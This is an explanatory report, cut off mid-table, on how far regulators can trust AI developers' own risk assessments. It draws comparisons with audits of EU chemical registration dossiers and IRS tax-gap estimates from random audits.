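# How reliable are AI developers' assessments of their own models' risk?

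## What AI developers decide about their own models' risk

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence get most of their information from the companies they regulate. A company that sells an AI system usually decides for itself whether the system counts as high-risk under the law. Companies that train large general-purpose models usually run their own tests of whether a model could help someone mount a serious cyberattack or make a biological weapon. A self-assessment is a developer's report of such a judgement about its own product.

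Lawmakers let developers assess their own models' risk mainly because developers hold the technical knowledge. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes California's AI law as a system in which companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies have the power to verify the companies' claims. Older systems of regulation work the same way. Chemical companies in the European Union assess the hazards of the substances they register, and taxpayers calculate their own income. Authorities have been checking these declarations for many years, much longer than they have been checking AI developers' claims.

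AI developers make two kinds of self-assessment. In a self-classification, the developer decides whether a system falls into a legal risk class, which determines the duties that apply to it. The developer does this mostly by comparing the system's intended use with the legal text. A dangerous-capability evaluation is more like an experiment. The developer tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm and draws a conclusion from the result.

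### Placing a system outside the high-risk class

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, relies on self-classification for a large group of products. Its Annex III lists areas of use, among them recruitment, credit scoring, education and policing, in which AI systems count as high-risk. Their providers (the Act's term for whoever develops a system and markets it under its own name) must manage risks, control the quality of training data and keep technical documentation. Article 6(3) offers a way out for systems that pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the amended Act, gives four conditions, any one of which is enough:

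- the system performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment in one of the listed areas.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, whichever condition it meets.

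If a tool that employers use to handle job applications only converts CVs into a common format, "narrow procedural task" describes it well. If it also ranks the applications for a recruiter to read, the provider could call that preparatory work. A sceptic could answer that few recruiters read to the bottom of the list, and that scoring people on their work history is profiling anyway. The provider decides which classification applies, and no authority has to approve that decision before the system is marketed. The provider does have to write down its assessment before marketing the system, register the system in an EU database, and hand over the written assessment if a national authority asks.

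The European Commission proposed on 19 November 2025 to drop the registration duty as part of a package of simplifications, but a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026 kept it, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital legislation. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" but shortens the form. Providers still state the system's intended purpose and the condition on which they rely, but they no longer briefly summarise their grounds or list the member states where they sell the system. Anyone who verifies a self-assessment will therefore find in the database that a provider relied on "preparatory task", and will have to request the file to learn why.

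These classification rules apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than under the original Act. High-risk systems already on the market by then are exempt from the Act's requirements unless their design changes significantly, so the database will hold few older products at first. Existing systems that public authorities use, however, must comply by August 2030.

AI inside regulated products, such as lifts or medical devices, falls under different rules, which apply from 2 August 2028. Under these rules, much depends on whether the AI is a "safety component". The amended definition says a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, and the provider determines that purpose. However, the legislators added that a component whose failure would endanger health and safety counts as a safety component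 whatever purpose the provider gives it.

### One determination from test to publication

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models began this practice themselves. Several publish safety frameworks, which specify in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A capability threshold is the level at which a framework or a law calls for stronger safeguards. To test whether a model has reached one, a developer might ask novices to simulate the core steps of a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without, and measure how much more often the helped group succeeds. The developer's conclusion that the model is above or below the threshold is called a determination. A model report sets out the evaluations, determinations and safeguards for one model, and companies often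 publish it as a "system card" or "model card".

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research itself. The worry is that capabilities could then advance faster than safeguards. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the wording in force since July 2026. Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects overall capabilities to progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and when AI automation, rather than more computing power or other inputs, is a plausible cause. Writing this definition was Anthropic's first judgement, and its later judgements depend on it.

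Developers also choose which tests to use. Anthropic, for example, uses a capability index adapted from one by the research group Epoch AI. In its usual form, the index gives the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* as σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where C_m is the model's ability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, α_b is how steeply scores rise around that difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. Fitting all the scores together produces one ability figure per model. In *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, hugobowne notes that the estimate can be made from any subset of benchmarks. This helps when results are missing, but it also lets the developer decide which benchmarks to include.

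Anthropic also tests how far a model can substitute for its researchers. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports scores of 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for an unreleased "Model 2". Someone at the company has to judge whether 62.8% is close to replacing a researcher or still far from it, because the score alone is not enough to tell.

When the developer runs the tests, the results depend on elicitation, which is the effort put into getting the model's best performance through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. A model with one attempt and no tools tends to score lower than the same model with ten attempts and a code interpreter. A developer that stops early can report an accurate score and still understate what the model can do. Differences in test setup also make scores harder to compare between models. Radar Digital's *Anthropic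 compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cautions that the index scores Anthropic published in December 2026 came from different evaluation configurations.

In an earlier assessment, for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic used the model's score as evidence about the pace of progress. The company fitted a straight line to the scores of its eight leading models up to Opus 4.6, according to a passage that a commenter quotes under the LessWrong post *Over eight months of progress in two*. The line rose by about 13.6 index points a year. Opus 4.7 scored about 1.0 point above the line, which Anthropic judged to be within the error bars.

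This judgement depends on small differences. The trend line, fitted to eight models, rises 13.6 points a year, or about one point every four weeks. If the pace had doubled, a model that arrived two months later would be only about 2.3 points above that line. The choice of models also matters. Anthropic ended the series before Mythos Preview, and including a late model far above the line would have made the line steeper and any later models look more ordinary.

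The threshold's wording also needs interpretation. "Expects", "overall" and "plausibly" can each be read in different ways, and by November 2026 informed readers disagreed about them. Anthropic wrote in its stock-market prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra concluded that the company had already crossed it. She drew on *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit evaluator with deep access to the company. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. METR cautioned that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were as unsure as METR's own.

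Last, the developer decides what to publish and when. Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions freely but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any redactions in an earlier risk report, from February 2026, but according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, that report relied substantially on non-public material such as internal test suites and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. The August 2026 risk report described the situation as of 15 July, a delay that Mowshowitz thought long given the current speed of development.

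### What developers have to declare

Several laws now turn parts of this practice into a duty. The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Regime | Who must declare | Main declarations | Application |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 6(3) | Providers who consider an Annex III system not high-risk | Written assessment; database entry | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | All providers of such models, with more duties above a systemic-risk line | Technical documentation; for systemic-risk models also evaluations and risk mitigation | Since 2 August 2025; Commission can fine since 2 August 2026 |
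| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign it | Safety framework; a model report to the EU's AI Office | Voluntary, since August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 training operations; more duties above $500 million annual revenue | Safety framework; transparency report for each new model | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much as in California | Much as in California | From 1 January 2027 |
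| Illinois, SB 315 | Much as in California | As in California, plus a yearly independent audit | From 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model meets this condition if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, and may argue in the same notification that its model is an exception. This is also self-classification, but here the Commission can reject the provider's argument.

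The Code of Practice describes how a provider can meet the duties for such models. Signatories assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They send the AI Office a report with their results and their reasons for going ahead with the model. The Code asks them to limit the risk that their tests fail to draw out a model's full capabilities, but each signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. The Code has modest legal weight, since the 2026 amending regulation states that providers may rely on a code the Commission has found adequate but that codes give no presumption of conformity.

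DLA Piper (2026) finds the three American laws very similar in scope and substance, apart from the Illinois audits. All three require large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Under California's law, these developers must describe the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but they choose the thresholds themselves. They must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

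In Illinois, every covered developer's transparency report must give the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the steps they took under their framework (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). They must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The basic information can go in an ordinary system card, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, so the law partly adopts a document that companies were already writing. Illinois is also the first state to require an annual audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*), but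 that duty starts in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Until then, none of the three states requires an outside audit of what a developer declares.

### Training compute, a trigger that developers report themselves

Lawmakers chose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a trigger because it seems objective and a developer knows it before testing the model's capabilities. Outsiders usually have to estimate it, at roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, and companies rarely publish the number of parameters or tokens. A model with 200 billion parameters and 50 trillion tokens would come to 6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold and below the American one. Twice as many tokens would put it above both.

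In December 2026 Anthropic released internal training data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which allowed an unusual check on such estimates. It disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. Outside estimates had typically been too high. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure includes the training that follows the first, most compute-intensive phase, and many of the models used considerably less. After the disclosure, a commenter there was still guessing which Claude models had exceeded 10^26 operations.

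Some of the most capable models on the market can fall below the compute threshold in the American state laws, and regulators learn this when the developer chooses to reveal it. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone can miss capable models, and that an incident involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face escaped regulation for that reason. Since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25, which it expects to affect its own models more than most competitors'. The proposal is evidence of Anthropic's candour, but it does not make the compute figures any easier to verify, and most laboratories still keep theirs secret for competitive reasons.

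Compute would also remain only loosely related to capability under a lower threshold. Radar Digital gives an example from Kaplan's data: Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first phase of training, but differences in later training led them to score 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index.

### Kinds of error and kinds of check

A model report or registration contains many separate claims that a checker can test one at a time, such as "Opus 4.7 lies within the error bars of the trend" or "this system performs a preparatory task". The checker may find a claim right or wrong, or leave it undetermined if the evidence is inconclusive. When a developer has redacted the evidence, outsiders will probably have to leave many claims undetermined.

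A self-assessment can put the risk lower or higher than the evidence supports. A provider understates the risk if it registers a tool as "preparatory" when the tool profiles job applicants. It overstates the risk if it treats a program that only reformats CVs as high-risk and does paperwork the law doesn't require. The provider bears most of the burden of overstating, whereas understating saves it money and mostly harms other people. A checker who averages the two kinds of error so that they cancel out will miss the understated risks.

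How a checker picks cases determines what the results mean. In a random audit, a national authority might draw 50 of 1,000 registered exemptions by lot and find 5 wrong. It could then estimate that about 10% of all the exemptions are wrong, with a plausible range of roughly 3% to 22%. In a targeted check, the authority picks cases that look suspect or matter most, perhaps after a tip from a customer or a former employee. If it examines the 50 entries that mention ranking people and finds 20 wrong, it has caught more errors for the same work, but it can't use that 40% error rate to estimate the rate among the other 950.

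## What checks of chemical registration dossiers found

Since 2007 the European Union's REACH regulation (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals) has made chemical companies responsible for showing that people can use their substances safely. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must gather data on the substance's hazards and submit a dossier to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). ECHA checks that the dossier is complete, but it does not assess the quality of the data before the company may sell the substance.

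In many cases nobody assessed it afterwards either. German government scientists began their own checks in 2014, when the law required ECHA to examine only 5% of the dossiers in each volume band, and they went on to examine thousands. Their work is some of the best evidence on how well an industry documents the hazards of its own products, though the headline figures need careful reading.

### How a company registers a substance

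The amount of data a company must submit depends on the volume, with steps at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year. Each property it must report on is called an "endpoint". For repeated dose toxicity, for example, a company above 100 tonnes normally needs a study in which rodents receive the substance for 90 days. Other endpoints cover damage to genes, harm to unborn offspring, breakdown in the environment and toxicity to aquatic life. Companies that sell the same substance usually register it jointly, and one of them, the lead registrant, submits the shared data.

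REACH also aims to limit animal testing, so a company can meet many requirements without running the standard test. It can use results from a similar substance ("read-across"), predict a property from the molecule's structure with a computer model, or combine several studies that would be too weak on their own ("weight of evidence"). It can also waive a test, for instance because the substance reacts too violently with water or hardly anyone is exposed to it. If only a new test on vertebrates will do, the company proposes the test and waits for ECHA's approval.

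A chemical company that borrows or waives data must write its own justification. Similarly, an AI provider writes its own justification when it exempts a system from the high-risk class under Article 6(3) of the AI Act.

### The German checks

The German Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) checked registration dossiers for the German Environment Agency (UBA) and reported the results in three parts. In *REACH Compliance*, Springer, Herrmann and colleagues (2015) screened dossiers for substances that companies make or import in quantities of at least 1,000 tonnes a year. They started with 1,932 dossiers from lead registrants and companies that had registered alone, then dropped 118, nearly all because the company had treated its substance as part of a larger category. The remaining 1,814 were a nearly complete set for the 2010 registration deadline, so sampling error hardly matters.

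The screening covered eight subjects: damage to genes, repeated dose toxicity, toxicity to reproduction and development, biological breakdown, chemical breakdown, accumulation in organisms, ecotoxicity, and exposure of the environment. An assessor checked each dossier's entry on a subject, meaning everything the dossier contained about it, against a fixed series of questions, such as whether it included a study done to an accepted guideline and whether the laboratory had tested the right substance. If the company had borrowed data or waived the test, the assessor usually left the entry undetermined, because judging the justification would have taken too long. A dossier failed if any entry failed, and passed only if all eight passed.

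Under this rule, 58% of the 1,814 dossiers failed, 42% were undetermined and one passed. The lack of passes mostly reflects how shallow the screening was. A dossier with seven good studies and one well-argued read-across could not pass, and in most of the undetermined dossiers five or six entries remained unresolved. The 58% failure rate is more reliable. Most of the failing dossiers had missing or inadequate information on one or two endpoints. For 31 dossiers, Springer and colleagues could compare their human-health results with ECHA's much more thorough checks, and the two largely agreed.

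Oertel, Maul and colleagues (2017), in *REACH Compliance*, returned to the same 1,814 dossiers and examined many of the justifications the screening had skipped. Depending on the endpoint, 12% to 61% of entries failed, and 12% to 61% remained undetermined.

The last part has the strongest design. Oertel, Menz and colleagues (2020), in *REACH Compliance*, screened 2,053 dossiers for substances between 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year, then drew 500 at random for further checks. They first examined the form of each justification. For read-across, they checked for an acceptable study of the other substance and a documented reason to think the two substances were similar. They then looked more closely at selected difficult cases, mainly weight-of-evidence arguments. On average across eight endpoints, 45% of entries complied, 24% did not and 31% were undetermined.

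| Check | Dossiers | Unit counted | Complied | Failed | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tonnes and above, screening | 1,814 | Dossier | One dossier | 58% | 42% |
| 1,000 tonnes and above, after further checks | 1,814 | Entry | 34% | 33% | About 33% |
| 100 to 1,000 tonnes, screening | 2,053 | Entry | 24% | 8% | 67% |
| 100 to 1,000 tonnes, after further checks | 500 | Entry | 45% | 24% | 31% |

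### Why the failure rates differ

The 8% and 58% in this table are both correct, but someone could quote the first to praise the chemical industry or the second to condemn it.

Much of the difference comes from counting entries in one case and dossiers in the other. In the screening of high-volume substances, about 11% of entries failed, but each dossier has eight entries and fails if any one of them fails. If failures were independent, about 61% of dossiers (1 − 0.89^8) would fail, which is close to the 58% that Springer and colleagues found. They acknowledged that their rule could seem strict, since a company that has to supply so much information will probably get something wrong. They defended it because these substances are very widely used and each endpoint matters for health or the environment.

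For the substances between 100 and 1,000 tonnes, Oertel and colleagues gave only a minimum for the share of dossiers with at least one failure. That minimum is 46%, the failure rate for ecotoxicity, which was the highest of any endpoint. The true share would be that low only if every dossier with a failure also failed on ecotoxicity. If failures were independent, with an average rate of 24% per endpoint, roughly 89% of dossiers would contain at least one. Failures probably cluster, because a company that is careless about one endpoint is likely to be careless about others, so the true share is likely to lie between 46% and 89%.

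The depth of the check matters just as much. The average failure rate in this volume band was 8% after the screening and 24% after the further checks, although the companies had changed nothing in between. For repeated dose toxicity, the screening found 8.7% of entries at fault. Examining the form of the justifications raised this to 22.2%, and a closer look at weight-of-evidence arguments raised it to 26.0%. The share of entries with acceptable data also rose, from 15.0% to 45.0%, because the assessors were reclassifying undetermined entries as either acceptable or at fault. A checker who stopped after the screening would have missed about two thirds of the failures.

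A low failure rate can mean that the assessors left many entries undetermined. Reproductive toxicity had the lowest failure rate in the sample of 500, at 9%, but 76% of its entries were undetermined. Companies registering more than 1,000 tonnes of a substance must supply an elaborate study for this endpoint, but those registering between 100 and 1,000 tonnes need it only if other results give cause for concern. The assessors had no time to search for such results, so they often could not tell whether the study was required. The real failure rate for reproductive toxicity could therefore be between 9% and 85%. Across all eight endpoints, the equivalent range is 24% to 55%.

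It is also hard to say whether companies improved over time. Entries for substances between 100 and 1,000 tonnes failed less often (24%) than those for larger volumes (33%), and the dossiers were about three years more recent. Oertel and colleagues think the detailed guidance on read-across that ECHA had published in the meantime may have helped. However, the legal requirements were also lighter for some endpoints. Above 1,000 tonnes, a company must test developmental toxicity in two species, and only 19% of entries complied. Between 100 and 1,000 tonnes, one species is enough, and 56% complied. The assessors had also become more lenient on one point. In the earlier work, they failed an entry outright if the laboratory had tested a different substance and the company had not labelled the study as read-across, but in the later work they first searched the dossier for a read-across justification.

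### ECHA's own checks

ECHA's checks are more thorough than the German ones but cover far fewer dossiers, so the failure rate it finds depends on how it chooses them. If ECHA starts with dossiers that look suspect, that rate will probably be higher than the rate for all dossiers, and it could rise from year to year just because ECHA gets better at picking the bad ones.

ECHA finds similar kinds of fault to those in the German random sample. In 2017, it asked for more data on mutagenicity (damage to genes) in 94 of 139 decisions, and for long-term aquatic toxicity tests in 73. In the random sample, mutagenicity had the highest failure rate among the human-health endpoints, and ecotoxicity had the highest among the environmental ones. The percentages are not comparable, because ECHA's 94 out of 139 is a share of dossiers in which it had already found something wrong, while the German sample's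 32% for mutagenicity is a share of all dossiers.

The figures for recent years are harder to use. Product Safety Letter's *ECHA Faulted 208 for REACH Data in 2025* (2026) reports that ECHA sent companies 208 requests for more data in 2025 and carried out 214 compliance checks, which covered about 1,200 registrations for 196 substances. Some of those requests may have come from checks that began in 2024, so dividing 208 by 214 would not reliably show how often a check led to a request, even though the newsletter presents the requests as the outcome of the 2025 checks. The consultancy CIRS Group's *ECHA releases 2025 annual statistics on chemical evaluations* also gives 208 decisions, but it counts 190 comprehensive checks and 274 substances.

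JD Supra's *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers* also gives 208 decisions for 2024. According to both years' reports, ECHA followed up 241 earlier cases and found about 70% of the replies satisfactory. It would be quite a coincidence for all three figures to be identical in consecutive years, so anyone relying on them should first confirm them with ECHA.

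Britain has had its own version of REACH since it left the EU. Its regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), completed 13 checks in 2025, and six (46%) led to draft decisions, according to its *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)*. With so few cases, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 75%, even if HSE had chosen the dossiers at random. The dossiers were also unusual, because HSE checked only substances that nobody had registered under the EU system before 2021.

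ECHA's report on the years 2021 to 2025 describes mixed results and gives no overall failure rate. According to the EU website EU Transition Pathways, the report found that dossiers had improved but many substances still awaited full evaluation. The European Outdoor Group, a trade association, highlights the report's findings of incomplete data, late updates and persistent gaps for certain substances.

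### How dossiers fail

Companies rarely leave an entry blank. In the dossiers for 100 to 1,000 tonnes, only 12% of entries had an accepted guideline study of the registered substance, while 57% relied on substitute data or a waiver. Most of the failures found in the further checks were therefore in companies' arguments for using substitute data or waiving a study.

The most common substitute was read-across, in which a company uses data from another substance and has to explain why the two should behave alike. They might share a chemical group that causes the effect, break down into similar products in the body, or belong to a series in which the effect grows steadily from one member to the next. Oertel and colleagues found that 61% of the read-across arguments they checked met the formal criteria, 17% did not, and 21% were undetermined. In those that failed, the company either gave no adequate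 reason for the similarity or relied on an inadequate study of the other substance. Weight-of-evidence arguments did worse, with 28% passing, 24% failing and nearly half undetermined.

Companies sometimes seem to have borrowed data from another substance without acknowledging it. In the dossiers that Oertel and colleagues sampled for their 2017 report, the test material was not the registered substance in 28% of the key studies, the ones the company mainly relied on. This figure excludes studies labelled as read-across. The dossiers alone were not enough to tell whether a company had intended a read-across and filled in the form badly or had used a study of the wrong material.

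Companies often gave weak reasons for waiving tests. Many skipped a two-generation study, which tests whether a substance harms reproduction in animals and their offspring, arguing that other studies had found little toxicity. Springer and colleagues considered this acceptable if the company also showed that exposure was low, but companies usually had not. Companies also skipped the 90-day test because a shorter test had found little or no harm, although the longer test is meant to find harm that takes longer to appear. In the later study, about a fifth of the records for environmental endpoints did not make clear which legal ground the company was relying on, and hardly any of those passed.

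Some failures look like honest confusion. In the high-volume screening, damage to genes had the highest failure rate of any endpoint, at 28%. For this endpoint, the tests a company must do depend on the results of earlier ones. Springer and colleagues suspected that companies had misread the rules, and they found some of the rules ambiguous. Confusion is a less likely explanation when a whole required part is missing. In 266 of the 1,814 dossiers, the company had not assessed how the substance reaches the environment, although the substance's hazard classification required it.

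### Whether a data gap means danger

The chemical industry replies to findings like these that a data gap does not prove danger. A substance with a missing study may be harmless, and a company may have good reasons for its conclusion but have failed to document them properly. Oertel and colleagues at the BfR partly agree, stressing that a failed entry does not necessarily mean data are missing, since a company could sometimes fix it by improving its justification. They also warn that their categories do not match the outcomes of ECHA's legal compliance checks.

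The German figures don't show how many substances are more hazardous than their registrants believe. The assessors checked whether the data in a dossier met the legal requirements, but they did not repeat the experiments or look for harm. Although 24% of entries failed this check, the rate of understated risk could be much lower.

The same caution applies to the entries that passed. For most read-across arguments and waivers, the assessors checked only the form, not the science, so a company could pass with a properly completed document that relied on a poor analogy between two substances. ECHA also checks the science, so some of these entries would probably fail a full check.

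REACH also puts the burden of proof on the company. Under its principle of "no data, no market", a company with gaps in its data has not yet shown what it had to show before selling. The missing studies are often the expensive ones on reproductive and long-term harm, which is hard to notice without a test, so a company that has not done them is not in a good position to reassure anyone about those hazards.

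### Companies that classify the same substance differently

Registration dossiers mostly contain evidence. A second EU law, the CLP Regulation on classification, labelling and packaging, requires companies to use that evidence to classify a substance's hazards. For some substances the EU has set a binding classification, such as "may cause cancer". For hazards without a binding classification, each company classifies the substance itself and notifies ECHA, which publishes the notifications in an inventory.

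A substance's classification affects what the company must do next, much as an AI system's does under the AI Act. A company that registers a substance must assess exposure only if the substance is classified as hazardous, or if it persists and accumulates in the environment. Springer and colleagues passed almost a third of the entries on environmental exposure because the substance had no classification that required an assessment. A company that misses a hazard can therefore avoid further work as well as a warning label.

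Two companies can notify different hazards for the same substance, such as serious eye damage in one notification and only eye irritation in the other. The law requires them to make every effort to agree, but the inventory can hold both entries until they do. Checkers can easily find these disagreements by computer, without laboratory work. If both companies sell the same material and have the same evidence, at least one notification is wrong.

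The condition that the material be the same is often hard to meet. Two products with the same name can contain different impurities, and an impurity can make one of them hazardous. Oertel and colleagues tested how well companies identify their substances when they register jointly. For substances with one main constituent, 98% of the companies that had joined a registration belonged there. For substances with several main constituents, only 57% clearly did. Another 24% had either joined the wrong group or failed to demonstrate the identity of their substance, and the remaining 19% were undetermined. A checker who finds two different classifications should therefore establish what each company is selling before concluding that one of them is wrong.

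Agreement between companies is weaker evidence than it looks, because joint registrants share one set of data and often adopt the lead company's conclusions. If 30 companies report the same hazard, they may all be relying on one company's judgement.

### Registrants who grade their own studies

Companies also grade the quality of the studies they submit, using a scale that Hans-Joachim Klimisch and colleagues at the chemical company BASF published in 1997. A grade of 1 means "reliable without restriction", 2 means "reliable with restriction", 3 means "not reliable" and 4 means "not assignable", usually because the study is too poorly documented to judge. A study normally needs a 1 or a 2 to meet a data requirement on its own.

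In *Global Analysis of Publicly Available Safety Data for 9,801 Substances*, Luechtefeld, Maertens and colleagues (2016) extracted the public part of the REACH dossiers into a database and counted the reliability grades that companies had given to studies. Companies had rated 8.6% of the studies as not reliable, excluding those with a grade of 4, or 7.9% of all 539,675 graded studies.

*Criteria for Reporting and Evaluating ecotoxicity Data (CRED)* reports an exercise in which assessors applied the same scale to eight ecotoxicity studies, and 42% of their 121 ratings were "not reliable". The gap between this and the 8% in company dossiers does not prove that companies inflate their grades. The organisers chose the eight studies, and these may have been harder cases than a typical study in a dossier. Companies also have little reason to commission or submit a study that they expect to be useless.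 The ratings also depended heavily on the instructions. When assessors used a different method with more detailed criteria, they rated the same studies "not reliable" 54% of the time, and the share given the top grade fell from 8% to 2%.

Ingre-Khans, Ågerstrand and colleagues (2019), in *Reliability and relevance evaluations of REACH data*, examined how companies arrive at their grades. They collected 349 study summaries on repeated dose toxicity for 60 substances. They took 51 substances from a BfR list, 17 each from dossiers that BfR had rated good, less than good and inferior. The other nine were facing EU restrictions or authorisation. The sample is not representative of REACH as a whole, and one substance, the plasticiser DEHP, accounts for 24% of the summaries.

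Companies had rated 10% of these studies as not reliable, close to the figure in the large database. The ratings differed greatly by source. Reports that industry had produced or paid for made up 93% of the 107 studies with the top grade. Companies rejected 5 of the 215 industry reports (2%) and 30 of the 134 studies from the published scientific literature (22%). This contrast is less certain because 21 of the 35 rejected studies were about DEHP.

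Companies may favour their own evidence, but the grading scale could also explain why industry studies get higher grades. The scale rewards studies that follow official test guidelines and Good Laboratory Practice, a set of rules for procedures and record-keeping. Industry studies usually follow both because regulators require it, and university researchers seldom do. In 65% of the top-graded cases, the company gave compliance with such rules as its only reason. But a laboratory can follow every rule and still design a study badly or misinterpret the result. In one case, a company marked down a study partly because it predated the rules, although an audit had found no problems with the study.

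Ingre-Khans and colleagues did not regrade the studies, so they could not determine how many grades were wrong. Outsiders would struggle to check the grades from the public dossiers, which contain summaries prepared by the companies and do not identify the industry reports being summarized. Only 12% of the summaries explicitly gave a reason for the grade, and many companies wrote no more than a phrase such as "acceptable for assessment".

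Other people still rely on these grades. The BfR scientists themselves used them to decide which studies to consider. They set aside key studies that companies had graded 3 or 4 and generally accepted grades of 1 or 2, so an inflated grade could have helped an entry pass the German checks. For *Characterization of medical device constituents*, toxicologists searched REACH dossiers in 2023 and 2024 for data to derive exposure limits for substances in medical devices. They, too, kept only studies graded 1 or 2.

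## What audits of self-assessed tax found

The German scientists who reviewed chemical dossiers mostly checked whether a company had supplied the data the law required. Tax auditors can go further and measure any understatement by working out what a taxpayer should have declared and comparing it with the return.

Some tax authorities also carry out random audits, which show that people declare income accurately when someone else, such as an employer, has already reported it to the authority, and much less accurately when nobody has. AI regulators have few such independent reports, which come from someone other than the party being assessed.

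### From a sample of audits to a national estimate

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a random sample of individual tax returns, drawn from groups with certain characteristics, such as self-employment. *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the method. Examiners work out what each taxpayer should have declared, and statisticians scale up the results. If the sample contains one in every 10,000 returns from a group, a $500 understatement on one return represents $5 million across the group. The IRS then adds an estimate of the income its examiners missed.

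These audits are the main source of data on the largest part of the "tax gap", the difference between the tax people and companies owe for a year and the tax they pay voluntarily and on time. The IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024) puts the gross gap at $696 billion out of $4,635 billion owed, so taxpayers paid about 85% voluntarily and on time. The IRS expects to receive another $90 billion late or through enforcement, leaving a net gap of $606 billion.

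Wrong self-assessments account for most of the gross gap. Taxpayers understated their tax by $539 billion, about 12% of all tax owed, on returns they filed on time. They declared another $94 billion but did not pay it on time, and people who missed the filing deadline failed to pay $63 billion on time.

These figures for tax year 2022 are based on audits of older returns. For individual income tax, the IRS took the error rates from its audits of 2014 to 2016 returns and applied them to the amounts people reported for 2022. The rates for large corporations come from audits of 2005 to 2011 returns, and those for payroll taxes from audits of 2008 to 2010 returns, according to the IRS's *Tax Gap Projections Methodology* (2024). The IRS chose the corporations because they looked risky, not at random, and used statistical methods to correct for that.

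The IRS assumed that taxpayers report as accurately as they did in 2014 to 2016, so its projected compliance rate was bound to come out near 85% again. Yet its press release (IRS, 2024) presented the steady rate as a finding and attributed the growing tax gap to the economy, "not a change in taxpayer behavior". The projections cannot support that claim because they assume that behaviour did not change. The IRS was more careful in its technical report, which says the figures are not predictions of compliance behaviour.

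The IRS's estimate of individual underreporting for 2022 depends partly on the growth rate it chose. It assumed that the understatement on each line of the individual return had grown as fast as the absolute value of the amounts reported there, counting losses as positive numbers. Using net amounts would have lowered the estimate by $39 billion, or about a tenth.

The IRS was due to publish a newer estimate of the American tax gap, for tax year 2023, in autumn 2025. It had not done so by 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest*. In *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, Johnson reports that the agency's chief executive has questioned the usefulness of the estimates and is reviewing the method. Johnson, who used to run the agency's research programme, thinks a review may be justified but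 should not delay publication.

### Misreporting by degree of independent reporting

The IRS groups income by how much third parties report about it. Employers report wages and withhold tax from them, and taxpayers misreport only 1% of this income. Payers also report most interest, dividends and pensions, but without the same withholding, and the misreporting rate is 6%. For income with little or no third-party reporting, such as sole proprietors' profits, the rate is 55%.

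The table shows how much tax the IRS estimates individuals understated for 2022 in each group, including one for income with partial reporting, such as capital gains.

| Independent report | Main kinds of income | Understated tax | Share of individual underreporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial, with withholding | Wages, salaries, tips | $9 billion | 2% |
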